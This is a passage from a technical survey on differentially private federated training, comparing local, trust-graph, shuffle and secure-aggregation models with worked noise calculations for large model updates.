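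Better randomisers cannot close this gap. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) proved that if each contributor sends one message, the error must be at least of order √n/ε. The proof compares a dataset of all zeros with one that has about √n/ε ones in random places. In the second dataset, any given contributor holds a one with probability of about 1/(ε√n). For small ε, switching from zero to one can change the probability of a report by a factor of at most about 1 + ε, so each report's probabilities differ between the datasets by a fraction of about 1/√n. Over n independent reports, these differences are together about as large as the random variation, which is too little to tell the datasets apart reliably. The server must therefore often give similar answers for both, although the true counts differ by about √n/ε.

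Beimel and colleagues also allowed the server to query contributors over several rounds. Their bound weakens as the number of rounds grows, but reaching constant error would still take about √n rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

One way around these bounds is to correlate the contributors' noise. Two contributors could agree on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Both reports would look noisy, but their sum would be exact. Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* that suitably correlated noise can bring the error of a sum as close as desired to the lowest possible in the central model. Each contributor keeps the full ε guarantee even if the server learns everyone else's data and noise.

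This is consistent with the lower bounds, which assume that the server sees all communication. Here the contributors share randomness that the server never sees. But Pathegama and colleagues leave open how to generate the noise securely, and anyone who learns a contributor's noise can subtract it. The contributors would have to trust whatever procedure produces the noise, so this is "local" only in the sense that the noise is added before the data is sent.

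The √n gap also matters less when the researcher wants to learn about a wider population. If the 10,000 people are a random sample, sampling alone causes an error of about 46 people, and randomised response roughly doubles the total error to 98. *Separating Local & Shuffled Differential Privacy via Histograms* (Balcer and Cheu, 2020) cites a general version of this result: estimating a proportion to within α takes on the order of 1/(α²ε²) people in the local model. Without privacy it takes about 1/α², so at ε = 1 the two differ only by a constant factor. Local privacy is therefore practical for surveys with one question, but much harder for model updates because they have so many entries.

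### An update with a billion entries

In the running example, each person now adds to their own update the noise that a curator would add once to the sum, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the d = 1 billion entries. That noise has a length of about 31,600, so a single report is almost pure noise. Summing n reports gives each entry a noise of standard deviation √n, and dividing by n leaves 1/√n. The average update therefore has

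noise length ≈ √d / √n.

For a million people, the noise has a length of about 32, a thousand times the 0.03 that a curator would need. That gives ρ = ½ if a person's update is compared with a blank one. The local definition instead compares any two updates the person could send, which doubles the noise length needed for the same ρ to about 63.

For the twenty organisations, the length is about 7,100, compared with 1,600 for a curator. The increase is only a factor of √20, or about 4.5, but a length of 1,600 was already unworkable.

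Sampling error is no longer large enough to mask the privacy noise. The average update of a million randomly chosen people is at most about 0.001 away from the population's average, however many entries the update has. The privacy noise is √d times larger, where d is the number of entries.

Training the full model for longer does not solve the problem either. Even if every update pointed the same way, the million people would need 1,000 rounds for the accumulated signal to match the accumulated noise. By then ρ would be 500, which at δ = 10⁻⁸ means an ε of about 690.

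Fine-tuning with LoRA is more realistic. With a million trainable parameters, the noise length for a million people falls to about 1. The noise in each entry is then 0.001, towards the noisy end of the range that McKenna and colleagues tested. The twenty organisations would still have a noise length of about 220.

### Better local randomisers

For a single report, there are better choices than Gaussian noise. The best known is PrivUnit, which Bhowmick and colleagues developed in 2018. It works like randomised response, with directions in place of "yes" and "no". The contributor treats the update as a direction on a high-dimensional sphere and draws a cap around it containing all sufficiently similar directions. With a fixed probability p, the contributor picks a random direction from inside the cap, and otherwise picks one from the rest of the sphere. Multiplying the result by a fixed factor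 makes the reports correct on average.

Asi and colleagues proved that PrivUnit with the best settings has the lowest possible worst-case error of any method that is right on average and has each contributor send one message. Its squared error in the average is of order

d / (n · min(ε, ε²)).

This matches earlier results up to a constant. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) had already proved upper and lower bounds of the same order for estimating means and several other quantities. Asi and colleagues settled which method has the best constant. Both results keep d in the formula, and above ε = 1, doubling ε only halves the squared error.

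In the running example with a million people, the formulas for PrivUnit give a noise length of about 13 at ε = 6.6, compared with 63 for Gaussian noise. For one round, choosing a better randomiser therefore reduces the noise almost fivefold, but no method of this kind can reduce it further.

PrivUnit's advantage can disappear over many rounds. Bun and Steinke show that a method with δ = 0 satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. Under this bound, PrivUnit needs ε = 1 to guarantee ρ = ½, and its noise length is then about 80, larger than the Gaussian figure.

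PrivUnit's reports are also large. A report of a billion 32-bit numbers takes up four gigabytes, and every contributor has to upload one in every round. *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) solves most of this problem with ProjUnit. Each contributor projects its update onto a random subspace with far fewer dimensions, rescales it to length 1 and applies a close variant of PrivUnit there. The contributor then sends the short result and a random seed, which the server uses to reconstruct the subspace.

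A projection discards most of the update, but different contributors discard different parts, and the resulting error is small next to the privacy noise. ProjUnit's total error is close to the optimum. The size of a report grows only with ε and the square of the logarithm of d, which keeps reports small but cannot make them less noisy. Asi and colleagues measured the error on vectors with 32,768 entries and describe 10⁵ to 10⁷ as a common range for such methods, so a billion entries would be well beyond their tests.

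Contributors may also want different levels of protection. In *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy* (2025), each contributor chooses its own ε and the server computes a weighted average of the reports. The paper proves that the best weighted average is within a constant factor of optimal. A consortium could therefore accept a cautious member without forcing the others to add as much noise.

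### What the extra noise buys

A contributor's raw data stays private even if no other party can be trusted. A hacker who breaks into the server finds only noisy reports, and a court order to preserve the server's data covers only those same reports. If nineteen of twenty organisations collude, they can subtract their own reports from the total, but this gives them only the twentieth's report with all of its noise. Beimel and colleagues show that a local protocol that is private against the server is also private against any coalition of the other parties.

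Balcer and Cheu point out that contributors have to trust only that their own randomiser runs correctly. But on a phone, the company that runs the server often also writes the software that adds the noise, and a bug or a malicious update could switch the noise off.

The guarantee can also be weak even when the protocol works as intended. The privacy blogger who writes as Ted notes in *Local vs. central differential privacy* that practical systems often use a high ε to make up for the noise. Asi and colleagues report that values of 4 to 12 or more are common. In a yes-or-no survey, randomised response at ε = 4 has people lie about once in 56 answers. At ε = 12 they lie about once in 163,000, so the server can in effect treat each answer as true. Asi and colleagues say that such values may be justifiable if a shuffler or an aggregation step improves the privacy afterwards, but the contributor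 then relies on another party again.

Repeated reports weaken the protection further. If the tax researcher asked the same person 100 times and the person tossed new coins each time, about 75 answers would be true, and the researcher could tell which answer was the real one. People in a survey could avoid this by tossing the coins once and repeating the resulting answer. That does not work in training, because each round requires a new update computed from the same data.

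### Trusting some partners but not others

Hospitals in a consortium may trust a neighbouring hospital with their updates but not a competitor or a technology company. The central model would require them to trust more parties than they do, while under the local model they would add noise before sending updates even to a hospital they trust. *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues at Google, 2024) provides a definition for such cases.

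A *trust graph* has one point for each party and a line between any two parties that trust each other with their data. For each party v, the pooled view is everything held by the parties v does not trust, including all the messages they sent and received. A protocol satisfies (ε, δ)-trust graph differential privacy if, for every v and whatever data the other parties hold, this pooled view satisfies the usual inequality when v's data changes.

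In a trust graph, trusting someone does not mean trusting the people they trust. *Differential privacy on trust graphs*, Google's summary of the work (Manurangsi and Wang, 2025), gives an example in which Alice shares her location with Bob, who shares his own with Carol and Dave. Carol and Dave must still be unable to work out Alice's location, even if they pool their information with a fifth person, Eve.

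The definition reduces to the central model when the graph is a star, meaning that every contributor has a line to one central party and there are no other lines. It reduces to the local model when the graph has no lines.

The simplest method for summing data on a trust graph uses a *dominating set*, a group of parties such that everyone is either in the group or trusts someone who is. Each party outside the group sends its raw data to a member it trusts. Each member sums the data it holds, adds enough noise to protect one contributor, and publishes the result. If the group has m members, the total contains m independent draws of noise, so the squared error is m times that of the central model. The smallest possible m is 1 for a star graph and n, the number of parties, for a graph with no edges.

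The same method works for updates, and Manurangsi and Wang suggest it for federated training. With m members adding Gaussian noise, the noise in the average has length √(dm)/n. Suppose the twenty organisations are hospitals in three regions, and the hospitals in each region trust one lead hospital. The table gives the noise lengths for one round with ρ = ½ under adding or removing, and every figure doubles under replacement.

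| Who adds noise | Draws of noise | All 1 billion parameters | LoRA, 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curator | 1 | 1,600 | 50 |
| Three lead hospitals | 3 | 2,700 | 87 |
| Every hospital | 20 | 7,100 | 220 |

Regional trust removes most of the difference between the local and central models, and the benefit is larger when more people take part. If a million people each trusted one of 1,000 local institutions, the noise length for the full model would be about 1, compared with 32 in the local model.

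Ghazi and colleagues also found a method that sometimes needs less noise. Each party splits its number into random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece, and sends one to each party it trusts. Every party then publishes the sum of the pieces it holds plus a fraction of a full draw of noise. An outsider can learn about a party's number only by combining the published sums from that party and everyone it trusts, and the fractions of noise in those sums add up to at least one full draw.

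Suppose sixteen parties are arranged in a four-by-four grid, and each trusts everyone in its own row and column. The smallest dominating set has four members, so the squared error is four times the central figure. Each party's circle has seven members, including itself, so with splitting each party adds one-seventh of a draw, and the total is 16/7, or about 2.3 draws.

It is not clear whether that is the best possible. The proven lower bound depends on the *packing number*, the largest number of parties whose circles of trust do not overlap. These parties in effect do not trust one another, so the lower bound for the local model applies to them. In the grid, any two circles overlap, so the packing number is 1, which leaves a gap between 1 and 2.3. The gap can grow to the order of √n in larger graphs.

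It was much smaller in the nine real networks that Ghazi and colleagues examined, which included email, social and Bitcoin trust networks. The splitting method's guaranteed squared error was 0.2% to 21% of the local model's, so its typical error was about 5% to 45% as large as the local model's. These figures are probably optimistic for most of the networks, because people who exchange emails do not necessarily trust each other with raw data.

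Trusted partners can also be breached. In the method with lead hospitals, a breach of one lead exposes the raw updates of its whole region. Splitting is safer because each partner holds only a random piece, but an attacker who learns a breached partner's noise can remove that noise. Ghazi and colleagues therefore define a robust version in which the noise must still be enough if a set number of trusted partners are compromised.

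If seven hospitals all trust each other, each adds one-seventh of a draw of noise. To tolerate two compromised partners, each adds one-fifth, so that the remaining five still provide a full draw. The total rises to 1.4 draws, which makes the typical error about 18% larger. Ghazi and colleagues worked out this version for sums of whole numbers, but their direct method for vectors still relies on a dominating set. To protect model updates in the same way, the hospitals would first have to round every entry and calculate how much noise the whole vector needs.

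## The shuffle model: contributors add less noise and a shuffler hides who sent what

In the local model, the server knows who sent each report, so each report needs enough noise to protect its sender on its own. In the shuffle model, contributors still add their own noise, but a shuffler removes the names and mixes the reports. Each contributor can add less noise because their report is hidden among the others. Apple and Google used this method in the analytics for their Covid-19 exposure notification system, as Su, Cheng and Wang (2025) mention in *A Unified Framework and Efficient Computation for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling*.

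### The pipeline

Each contributor runs a local randomiser on its own data and encrypts the resulting report so that only the server can read it. The shuffler collects the encrypted reports and can see who sent them, but it forwards them in random order so that the server cannot match reports to contributors. The server, which papers on the subject call the *analyser*, then decrypts the reports and computes its estimate.

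Each report has a local budget, ε₀, which limits what the server could learn from it if it knew the sender. A separate budget, ε, limits what the server learns from the whole shuffled batch. ε can be much smaller than ε₀, an effect called *amplification by shuffling*. Every ε in this section follows the standard results in using the replacement convention, which compares datasets of equal size that differ in one contributor's data.

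Feldman, McMillan and Talwar point out in *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) that revealing only the sum of the reports, as secure aggregation does, protects contributors at least as well as shuffling does, because the sum can be computed from the shuffled reports and further processing cannot weaken the guarantee. Contributors can also round or compress their reports before sending them without affecting the proof.

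### Other people's noise as cover

The tax survey from the local model shows where the amplification comes from. Each of 10,000 people gives the true answer with probability ¾. This is equivalent to answering truthfully half the time and otherwise sending the result of a fair coin toss. About 5,000 of the answers are then coin tosses, and the number of "yes" answers among them has a standard deviation of about 35.

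After shuffling, the server learns only the total number of "yes" answers. Even if it already knows everyone's true answer except one woman's, and knows which of the others tossed coins, her answer is hard to detect. It changes the total by at most 1, while the coin tosses typically move the total by 35.

Borja Balle and colleagues turned this argument into a general proof in 2019 and called the random answers a *privacy blanket*. The blanket is the part that all of a randomiser's output distributions have in common. For each possible report, this common part is the lowest probability that any input gives that report. In the survey it is ¼ for "yes" and ¼ for "no", so ½ of the reports belong to the blanket.

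Feldman and colleagues use a different kind of cover, which they call clones. Suppose the server's operator wants to know whether the woman's data is x or x′. Because the randomiser has a budget of ε₀, any other contributor's report is at least e^(−ε₀) times as likely to take a given value as hers would be. The proof can therefore treat each other contributor's report as a draw from one of three distributions: that of someone with data x, with probability e^(−ε₀)/2; that of someone with data x′, with the same probability; or a leftover distribution the rest of the time.

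With a million contributors and ε₀ = 4, this gives about 18,300 clones, roughly half of each kind. The number of each kind varies with a standard deviation of about 68, while the woman's own report adds just one to either count. Even a server that knew which reports were clones, and of which kind, would struggle to tell which count she had increased.

The clones proof is simpler, and it also covers contributors who report one after another with a randomiser that depends on earlier reports, as in a single pass of training. It also gives a much better formula for an arbitrary randomiser. When ε₀ is large, the clones formula grows with e^(ε₀/2), while the blanket's grows with e^ε₀. At ε₀ = 4, these terms differ by a factor of about 7.

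The blanket's weakness came from the approximations its inventors used to calculate a numerical bound. Su and colleagues prove that, for any particular randomiser, no analysis that splits up the reports in this general way can give a tighter bound than the blanket.

### The bound, and what it gives

Feldman and colleagues' theorem is that n shuffled reports, each with local budget ε₀, satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

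ε ≤ ln( 1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · ( 8√(e^ε₀ ln(4/δ) / n) + 8e^ε₀/n ) ),

provided that ε₀ ≤ ln( n / (16 ln(2/δ)) ).

For a million people, ε₀ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the fraction in front is 0.964 and the bracket after it is 0.264, so ε = ln 1.254, or about 0.23. The condition allows ε₀ up to 8.1. At ε₀ = 8, a report has almost no protection on its own, but the formula gives ε = 1.09 for the shuffled batch, which is a respectable guarantee.

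Shuffling also lowers the survey's ε, from 1.1 to 0.27 at ε₀ = ln 3. The researcher could instead keep ε near 1.1 and let people lie less often. With 10,000 people, the condition allows ε₀ up to about 3.5, so people lie about once in 34 answers instead of once in four. The typical error of the count then falls from 87 people to 18, which is still larger than the 1.3 a curator would achieve.

The theorem guarantees no amplification for twenty organisations. At δ = 10⁻⁸ its condition needs more than 305 contributors even for an ε₀ close to zero, so it fails for every local budget. The reason is that none of the other nineteen organisations may act as a clone. The chance of this is about one in 6,000 at ε₀ = 1, which is far more than δ, and 70% at ε₀ = 4. Feldman and colleagues also give numerical evidence that the failure is not just a weakness of the proof. They find no amplification when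 ln(1/δ) is of the same order as n·e^(−ε₀), the expected number of clones. For twenty organisations, ln(1/δ) is 18 and the expected number of clones cannot exceed 19.

For large crowds, by contrast, the formula overstates ε. For the million people at ε₀ = 4, it gives 0.23, while approximating the clone counts by a bell curve gives about 0.065. Feldman and colleagues provide software that does this calculation exactly.

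Su and colleagues' newer method gives even tighter bounds. It uses a fast Fourier transform to compute the blanket bound for a specific randomiser, which makes it practical to add up the effects of many independent reports. Their values of ε are at least 10% lower than earlier ones in every setting they tried, and up to 50% lower when ε₀ is large and the crowd is small. Their lower bounds are close to their upper bounds, so better accounting could reduce ε only slightly further for these randomisers.

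In 2023 Feldman and colleagues released a "stronger clone" analysis that roughly doubled the expected number of clones, but its proof had an error. It mixed the leftover part of the target's report with the leftovers of the others, so no valid procedure can reconstruct the real reports from the simplified counts. The corrected version proves the general bound only for a restricted class of randomisers. Su and colleagues list several later papers that built on the faulty version, so a privacy budget calculated from one of them may be too low.

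### Several messages per contributor

Contributors can add much less noise if each can send more than one message. Suppose each person has a number and the server wants the total. Each person adds a very small amount of noise to their number, then splits the result into several random pieces that add up to it, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed maximum. They send each piece as a separate message. After shuffling, the server cannot tell which pieces belong together, so it learns only the noisy total.

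Contributors can add less noise because each report no longer has to protect its sender on its own. In the split-message protocol, only the total noise has to be large enough. Each of n contributors can supply 1/n of the variance that a curator would have added, so the error is close to a curator's and does not grow with √n. For the tax survey, the error is close to 1.3 people.

Balle, Bell and Gascón (2023) note in *Amplification by Shuffling without Shuffling* that protocols with three messages per person can do things that no single-message protocol can. For counting "yes" answers, a 2021 protocol needs barely more than one message per person on average, because only a few people have to send extra noise messages.

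### Why model updates are harder

A shuffler removes the sender's name from an update but leaves the contents readable. This hardly matters in a survey, where one "yes" looks like any other. It matters more when training a large model, because two noisy updates with a billion entries each never look the same.

Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2024) worked out what this requires in *Private Vector Mean Estimation in the Shuffle Model*. One of their protocols, in which each contributor sends a single message, lays a grid over the space of possible updates. Each contributor rounds its update to a nearby grid point and usually sends that point, but sometimes sends a random one. The random points are the blanket, and they have to cover the whole grid to hide any contributor's update.

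A finer grid reduces the rounding error but has more points to cover. A million people can cover a grid of about 100 points for a single number. But for an update with a billion entries, the grid has 2^1,000,000,000 points even if each entry can take only two values, so the random reports cover almost none of them.

With the best choice of grid, the squared error of the sum is of order

d · n^(d/(d+2)),

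where d is the number of entries. Asi and colleagues prove that no single-message protocol can improve on this order when ε is around 1. The table shows what it means for a million people. It leaves out constant factors.

| Entries in the update | Typical error in each entry of the sum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 10 | 320 |
| 100 | 870 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Local model, any number | 1,000 |
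| Curator, any number | 1 |

Shuffling removes most of the local model's extra error when each contributor sends one number, but almost none of it when each sends a hundred. The exponent d/(d+2), where d is the number of entries, is about two billionths below 1 when d is a billion.

Constant factors still matter in practice, because shuffling lets contributors use a larger ε₀. Suppose a million people in the running example send reports made with PrivUnit, the best randomiser for a single report. The next table gives the noise length in the average update for one round at δ = 10⁻⁸. The last two columns give the noise length needed to reach the same final ε in the local model with PrivUnit and with a curator who adds Gaussian noise.

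| Local ε₀ | ε after shuffling | Noise with a shuffler | Noise in the local model | Noise with a curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 21 | 350 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 15 | 150 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.09 | 12 | 74 | 0.30 |

At an ε of about 1, the shuffler reduces the noise sixfold, but a curator would reduce it by another factor of 40. The tighter bounds would narrow that gap somewhat. There is little room to raise ε₀ further, because the theorem's limit grows only with the logarithm of n. The noise, with a length of 12, is still much longer than the signal, whose length is at most 1. With LoRA and a million trainable parameters, the noise length falls to about 0.4, which looks workable.

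PrivUnit is also no longer optimal once a shuffler is present. *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation* (2026) finds that it falls short by a constant factor and proposes a form of Gaussian noise mixed with a blanket instead.

Most training systems use plain Gaussian noise, which also gives each report its own small failure probability δ₀. In Feldman and colleagues' extension of their theorem, the δ for a batch of n reports grows by roughly n times δ₀. With a million people, every report would need a δ₀ of about 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the total near 10⁻⁸.

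Asi and colleagues show that if contributors send more messages, as they do for simple sums, a protocol can match a curator's error up to logarithmic factors. In their version, each contributor first transforms its update so that no entry is unusually large, then runs a protocol for single numbers on every entry, which takes about d messages. Another method needs about nε² messages, which is fewer if d is very large.

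They also prove that nobody can do much better. Any protocol that is right on average and matches a curator's error needs at least on the order of

min(nε², d) / log n

messages per contributor. The proof describes an attack. Suppose each person sends k messages and the server adds them all up. An attacker lists every possible way of picking k messages from the batch and adds up each selection. One of these selections consists of the target's own k messages, and its total has to be close to the target's update, or the protocol would not be accurate.

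The list has at most about (en)^k entries, where e is about 2.718, while at least 2^d possible updates are far enough apart to tell from one another. If k is much smaller than d/log n, the list can include only a tiny share of these updates, yet it includes the target's. Differential privacy rules this out because it requires the list to look nearly the same whatever the target's update was. The list would be far too long for anyone to run this attack on a real batch, but the definition has to hold against observers with unlimited computing power.

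In the running example with a million people and ε = 1, the formula gives about 72,000 messages per person per round, ignoring constant factors, so the shuffler must mix 72 billion messages each round. LoRA does not reduce this number, because it leaves a million trainable parameters and nε² is also a million, so the minimum of the two is unchanged.

For the twenty organisations, the formula gives only about seven messages each, which is manageable. But they would only match a curator's error. At ε = 1, a curator's noise for twenty contributors would have a length of about 16,000, so even a curator could not train the full model.

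### Who runs the shuffler

Balle and colleagues describe several ways to build a shuffler. Google's original 2017 design ran the shuffler in a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. A mix network passes messages through a chain of servers, each of which reorders them and changes their encryption. A shuffler can also be built from secure aggregation.

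In their own protocol, the contributors shuffle the messages themselves, so no separate shuffler is needed. A single server passes encrypted messages between them. The server can see who communicates with whom, whereas systems based on onion routing assume that it can't. The protocol arranges the messages in a square grid so that no contributor has to handle the whole batch. One contributor shuffles each row, then another shuffles each column. Everyone who shuffles also supplies a cryptographic proof that they did not replace any messages. The protocol tolerates some contributors dropping out, and it stays secure if the server colludes with a small fraction of the contributors.

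For a million contributors, the grid is 1,000 by 1,000. If each message were a full update of four gigabytes, a person's phone would have to download, shuffle and send back 1,000 of them, or four terabytes, so compressed reports like ProjUnit's would be essential.

Shuffling rows and columns once each also does not mix the batch perfectly. Balle and colleagues prove an amplification bound that grows with e^(5ε₀/2) instead of e^(ε₀/2), which at ε₀ = 4 is about 22,000 instead of 7. They do not think 5/2 is the best possible coefficient in the exponent, but they show that it cannot fall below 1.

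If the shuffler and the server collude, they can match every report to its sender, and contributors keep only their local guarantee. That guarantee is weak at the large ε₀ that shuffling allows. At ε₀ = 8, a person in a yes-or-no survey lies about once in 3,000 answers. Protocols in which each person sends several messages may have no local guarantee, since a shuffle protocol does not have to satisfy local differential privacy, as Feldman and colleagues point out. In the split-message protocol, colluding parties could add up the pieces from each sender and recover that person's number with only 1/n of the noise variance needed to protect it.

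Each contributor's privacy also depends on the others following the protocol. If only a fraction γ do, γn replaces n in the amplification bound, because the remaining reports may not help hide anyone's data. For a million people at ε₀ = 4, ε rises from 0.23 to 0.31 if half follow the protocol, and to 0.59 if a tenth do. Contributors who drop out weaken the guarantee in the same way. A server that can enrol fake participants could also weaken it deliberately, since it would recognise their reports and subtract them.

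If some contributors fail to add their noise, privacy weakens fairly gradually when every report has a local guarantee. When contributors supply only small shares of the noise, each has to add extra in case others withhold theirs, as in the robust version of the trust-graph method. Theorists have constructed shuffle protocols that satisfy a form of differential privacy with all n contributors but lose it if one drops out.

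### Poisoned reports

Anonymity also protects people who want to ruin the result. In the local model, the server can see when one person has sent a thousand reports, but after shuffling they look as if they came from a thousand people.

*Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this is for protocols in which the number of messages per person varies. In the efficient protocol for counting "yes" answers, honest people occasionally send extra noise messages, so a single attacker can send a number of false messages proportional to n without the server being able to prove that anyone cheated. Some protocols fix the number of messages per person, which lets the server detect that a batch is too large but not which messages to discard. Running the protocol twice and excluding suspicious participants from the second run does not help,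 because an attacker can behave well the first time.

Their defence arranges the contributors in a binary tree. Each leaf is one person, and each higher node is the group of everyone below it. Every group runs the shuffle protocol separately. The server compares each group's total with the sum of its two subgroups' totals. If the two differ by more than the noise could cause, the server discards the group's total and uses the subgroups' valid results instead. This limits the damage from a flood of false messages to small groups.

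A million people need a tree with about 20 levels, so each person takes part in about 20 protocols, and the privacy budget has to cover them all. Without an attack, the error of a count stays at the same order as before. One attacker can raise it to the order of log³ n, whereas previously there was no limit, and with several attackers the error grows in proportion to their number. The method works for any query whose answer for two groups combined is the sum of their separate answers. A sum of clipped updates qualifies, but Wang and colleagues tested only counts, sums of single numbers and frequencies.

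The problem is worse for long vectors. An honest contributor who switches to a different update can change the sum of clipped updates by a length of at most 2. Asi and colleagues prove that one malicious contributor can add a squared error of order d/log²(nd) in accurate protocols that only add up all the messages from one shuffler. In the running example with a million people, the error has a length of roughly 900.

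Giving each entry of the update its own shuffler would prevent this, because each person could be limited to one message per entry. But the system would have to keep a separate record for each combination of person and entry. For 100 million people and a million entries, Asi and colleagues estimate 12 terabytes of storage, compared with a few hundred megabytes for a single overall limit per person. They suggest that a trusted aggregator may be better where poisoning is a concern.

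*RAIN* tests how shuffling affects existing defences against malicious contributors in federated training. Some of these defences discard updates that lie far from the others, but local noise makes this method unreliable. Others track each contributor's behaviour over many rounds, which is impossible when updates are anonymous. In an experiment with 20% malicious contributors, two defences that had reached about 90% accuracy without shuffling fell below 45% with it.

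RAIN's own method keeps only the sign of each entry in the noisy update. It compares these signs with a reference direction computed from about 100 trusted public examples, and gives less weight to updates that disagree with that direction. Two servers shuffle and weight the updates as encrypted shares, so neither should see an individual update. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, accuracy stayed around 80% even when 90% of the contributors were malicious.

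These results show that robust training on shuffled reports is possible on easy tasks, but RAIN's privacy claims are less convincing. Its proof covers a single entry of the update, while the privacy loss of a whole update depends on every entry. The algorithm also has both servers derive both secret permutations from one shared seed. As written, each server would know the order that the shuffle is supposed to hide, and only the encryption of the shares would keep the updates private.

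### Experiments with shuffled training

Published experiments use small models or few contributors, and usually both. RAIN was tested only on image classification, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With no attackers and a stated ε of 10, it reached 87.6% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 80.6% for Camel, an earlier system for shuffled training. Ordinary training without privacy exceeds 99% on MNIST. Each RAIN contributor sent about 25 kilobytes per round, whereas a billion one-bit signs would take 125 megabytes before encryption.

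Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026), in *IntraShuffler*, trained somewhat larger models. Two were the image classifiers MobileNet and DenseNet, which have a few million parameters in their common versions. The other two forecast electricity use, and one of these was TimesFM, whose first public release has about 200 million parameters. Of the 200 contributors, 20 took part in each of 50 rounds. The contributors chose their own local ε₀ for each round, from 0.5 to 8, and the server gave less weight to noisier updates.

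Riya and colleagues tested what the server could still infer. They trained one model to remove noise from updates and another to guess what kind of data an update came from, such as data from a household that uses most of its electricity at night. The guesses were right 78% of the time without shuffling and 69% with it. For contributors with ε₀ above 4, shuffling lowered the attack's success rate from 81% to 72%. The server could also often recognise updates from the same contributor in different rounds, because each contributor's data shifted the model in a characteristic direction.

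The amplification theorem does not apply to batches this small, so this does not contradict it. At their δ of 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires at least 196 reports in a batch, and each round had 20. Each update also carried a label showing its contributor's ε₀, so it could be confused only with updates that had the same label. With five possible values, that left about three others on average.

As a remedy, Riya and colleagues propose shuffling each parameter separately among contributors with similar privacy budgets. The sum stays the same, but the server no longer sees any one contributor's complete update. This reduced the attack's accuracy to 33% and barely changed the forecasting error. They prove only that contributors keep their local privacy guarantees, so the evidence that this method improves on ordinary shuffling comes only from the attacks they tried.

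None of these experiments trained a language model. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) applies the shuffle model to users' queries to a finished language model, hiding them among dummy queries. A test of shuffled training that matched the theory would need thousands of contributors in every round. For a model with a billion parameters, it would also need either reports much noisier than a curator's or tens of thousands of messages from each person.

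## Secure aggregation without noise: what the exact sum still reveals

A server that trains a model needs only the sum of the contributors' updates. *Secure aggregation* gives it that sum without revealing any single update, and requires no shuffler or trusted curator. It is a form of *secure multi-party computation* (MPC), in which several parties use cryptography to compute a result without showing one another their inputs. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes the most influential design, which Google developed to train phone keyboards on text messages that users did not want to upload.

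### Masks that cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 12, 30 and 25, and the server should learn only the total, 67. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. For example, 61 + 89 gives 50, and 30 − 58 gives 72.

Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its own number and the other subtracts it.

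| Hospital | Own number | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +58 | +91 | – | 61 |
| B | 30 | −58 | – | +17 | 89 |
| C | 25 | – | −91 | −17 | 17 |
| Total | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |

The masks cancel in the total. A's message of 61 reveals nothing on its own, because A's masks are equally likely to add up to any number from 0 to 99, so any input could have produced it. In ordinary arithmetic A would have sent 161, and an unusually high or low message would hint at the input. The modulus must be larger than the largest possible total, or that total would wrap around.

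Each contributor clips and scales its model update, rounds every entry to a whole number and masks each entry separately. Two contributors agree on a short secret seed and each expand it into the same list of masks, so they do not need to exchange a billion random numbers.

### Recovering from dropouts

If C loses its connection before sending its message, the server adds 61 and 89 and gets 50, although A's and B's numbers add up to 42. The extra 8 comes from the masks that A and B shared with C. The server can remove it only with C's secret, so C has to leave that secret with the others in advance, in a form none of them can read alone.

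*Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, makes this possible. C draws a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at the height of its secret, and gives each hospital one point on the line. If the secret is 20 and the slope is 7, the first three points have heights 27, 34 and 41. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret, provided the arithmetic is again modular. Curves of higher degree allow any threshold t, so that t shares recover the secret and t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

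This recovery step can expose C's number if C was only slow. If its 17 arrives after the server has reconstructed C's masks, the server can remove them and read C's number, 25. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues have each contributor add a second, personal mask and share that secret too. The others help the server remove the pairwise masks of a contributor who dropped out, or the personal mask of one whose message arrived, but never both kinds for the same contributor.

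### Who must not collude

Contributors who collude without the server learn nothing about anyone else's input from the protocol's messages. A server that colludes with contributors is dangerous because it can combine their shares with those it collects from honest contributors. A malicious server can also collect both kinds of share by telling some contributors that contributor C dropped out and others that it did not.

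The fuller paper by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, proves that the inputs stay hidden if

2t > n + c,

where n is the number of contributors and c is the number colluding with the server. For three hospitals and a threshold of two, c must be zero. For twenty organisations, a threshold of 14 tolerates seven colluders and six dropouts. Organisations with reliable machines could raise the threshold to 18, which tolerates 15 colluders but only two dropouts.

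The proof against a malicious server also requires contributors to verify one another's identities. Otherwise, the server could pose as everyone else and collect all of one contributor's shares. Some designs spread trust over several servers. *PRoVeFL* (2026), designed for institutions such as hospitals and banks, uses two or more servers and assumes at least one is honest.

The masks add little communication. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that 1,024 contributors with about a million 16-bit entries each would send 1.73 times as much data as they would without protection. Dropouts add more overhead. In a test with 1,000 contributors and 100,000 entries, the server needed five seconds when everyone stayed and almost seven minutes when 30% dropped out.

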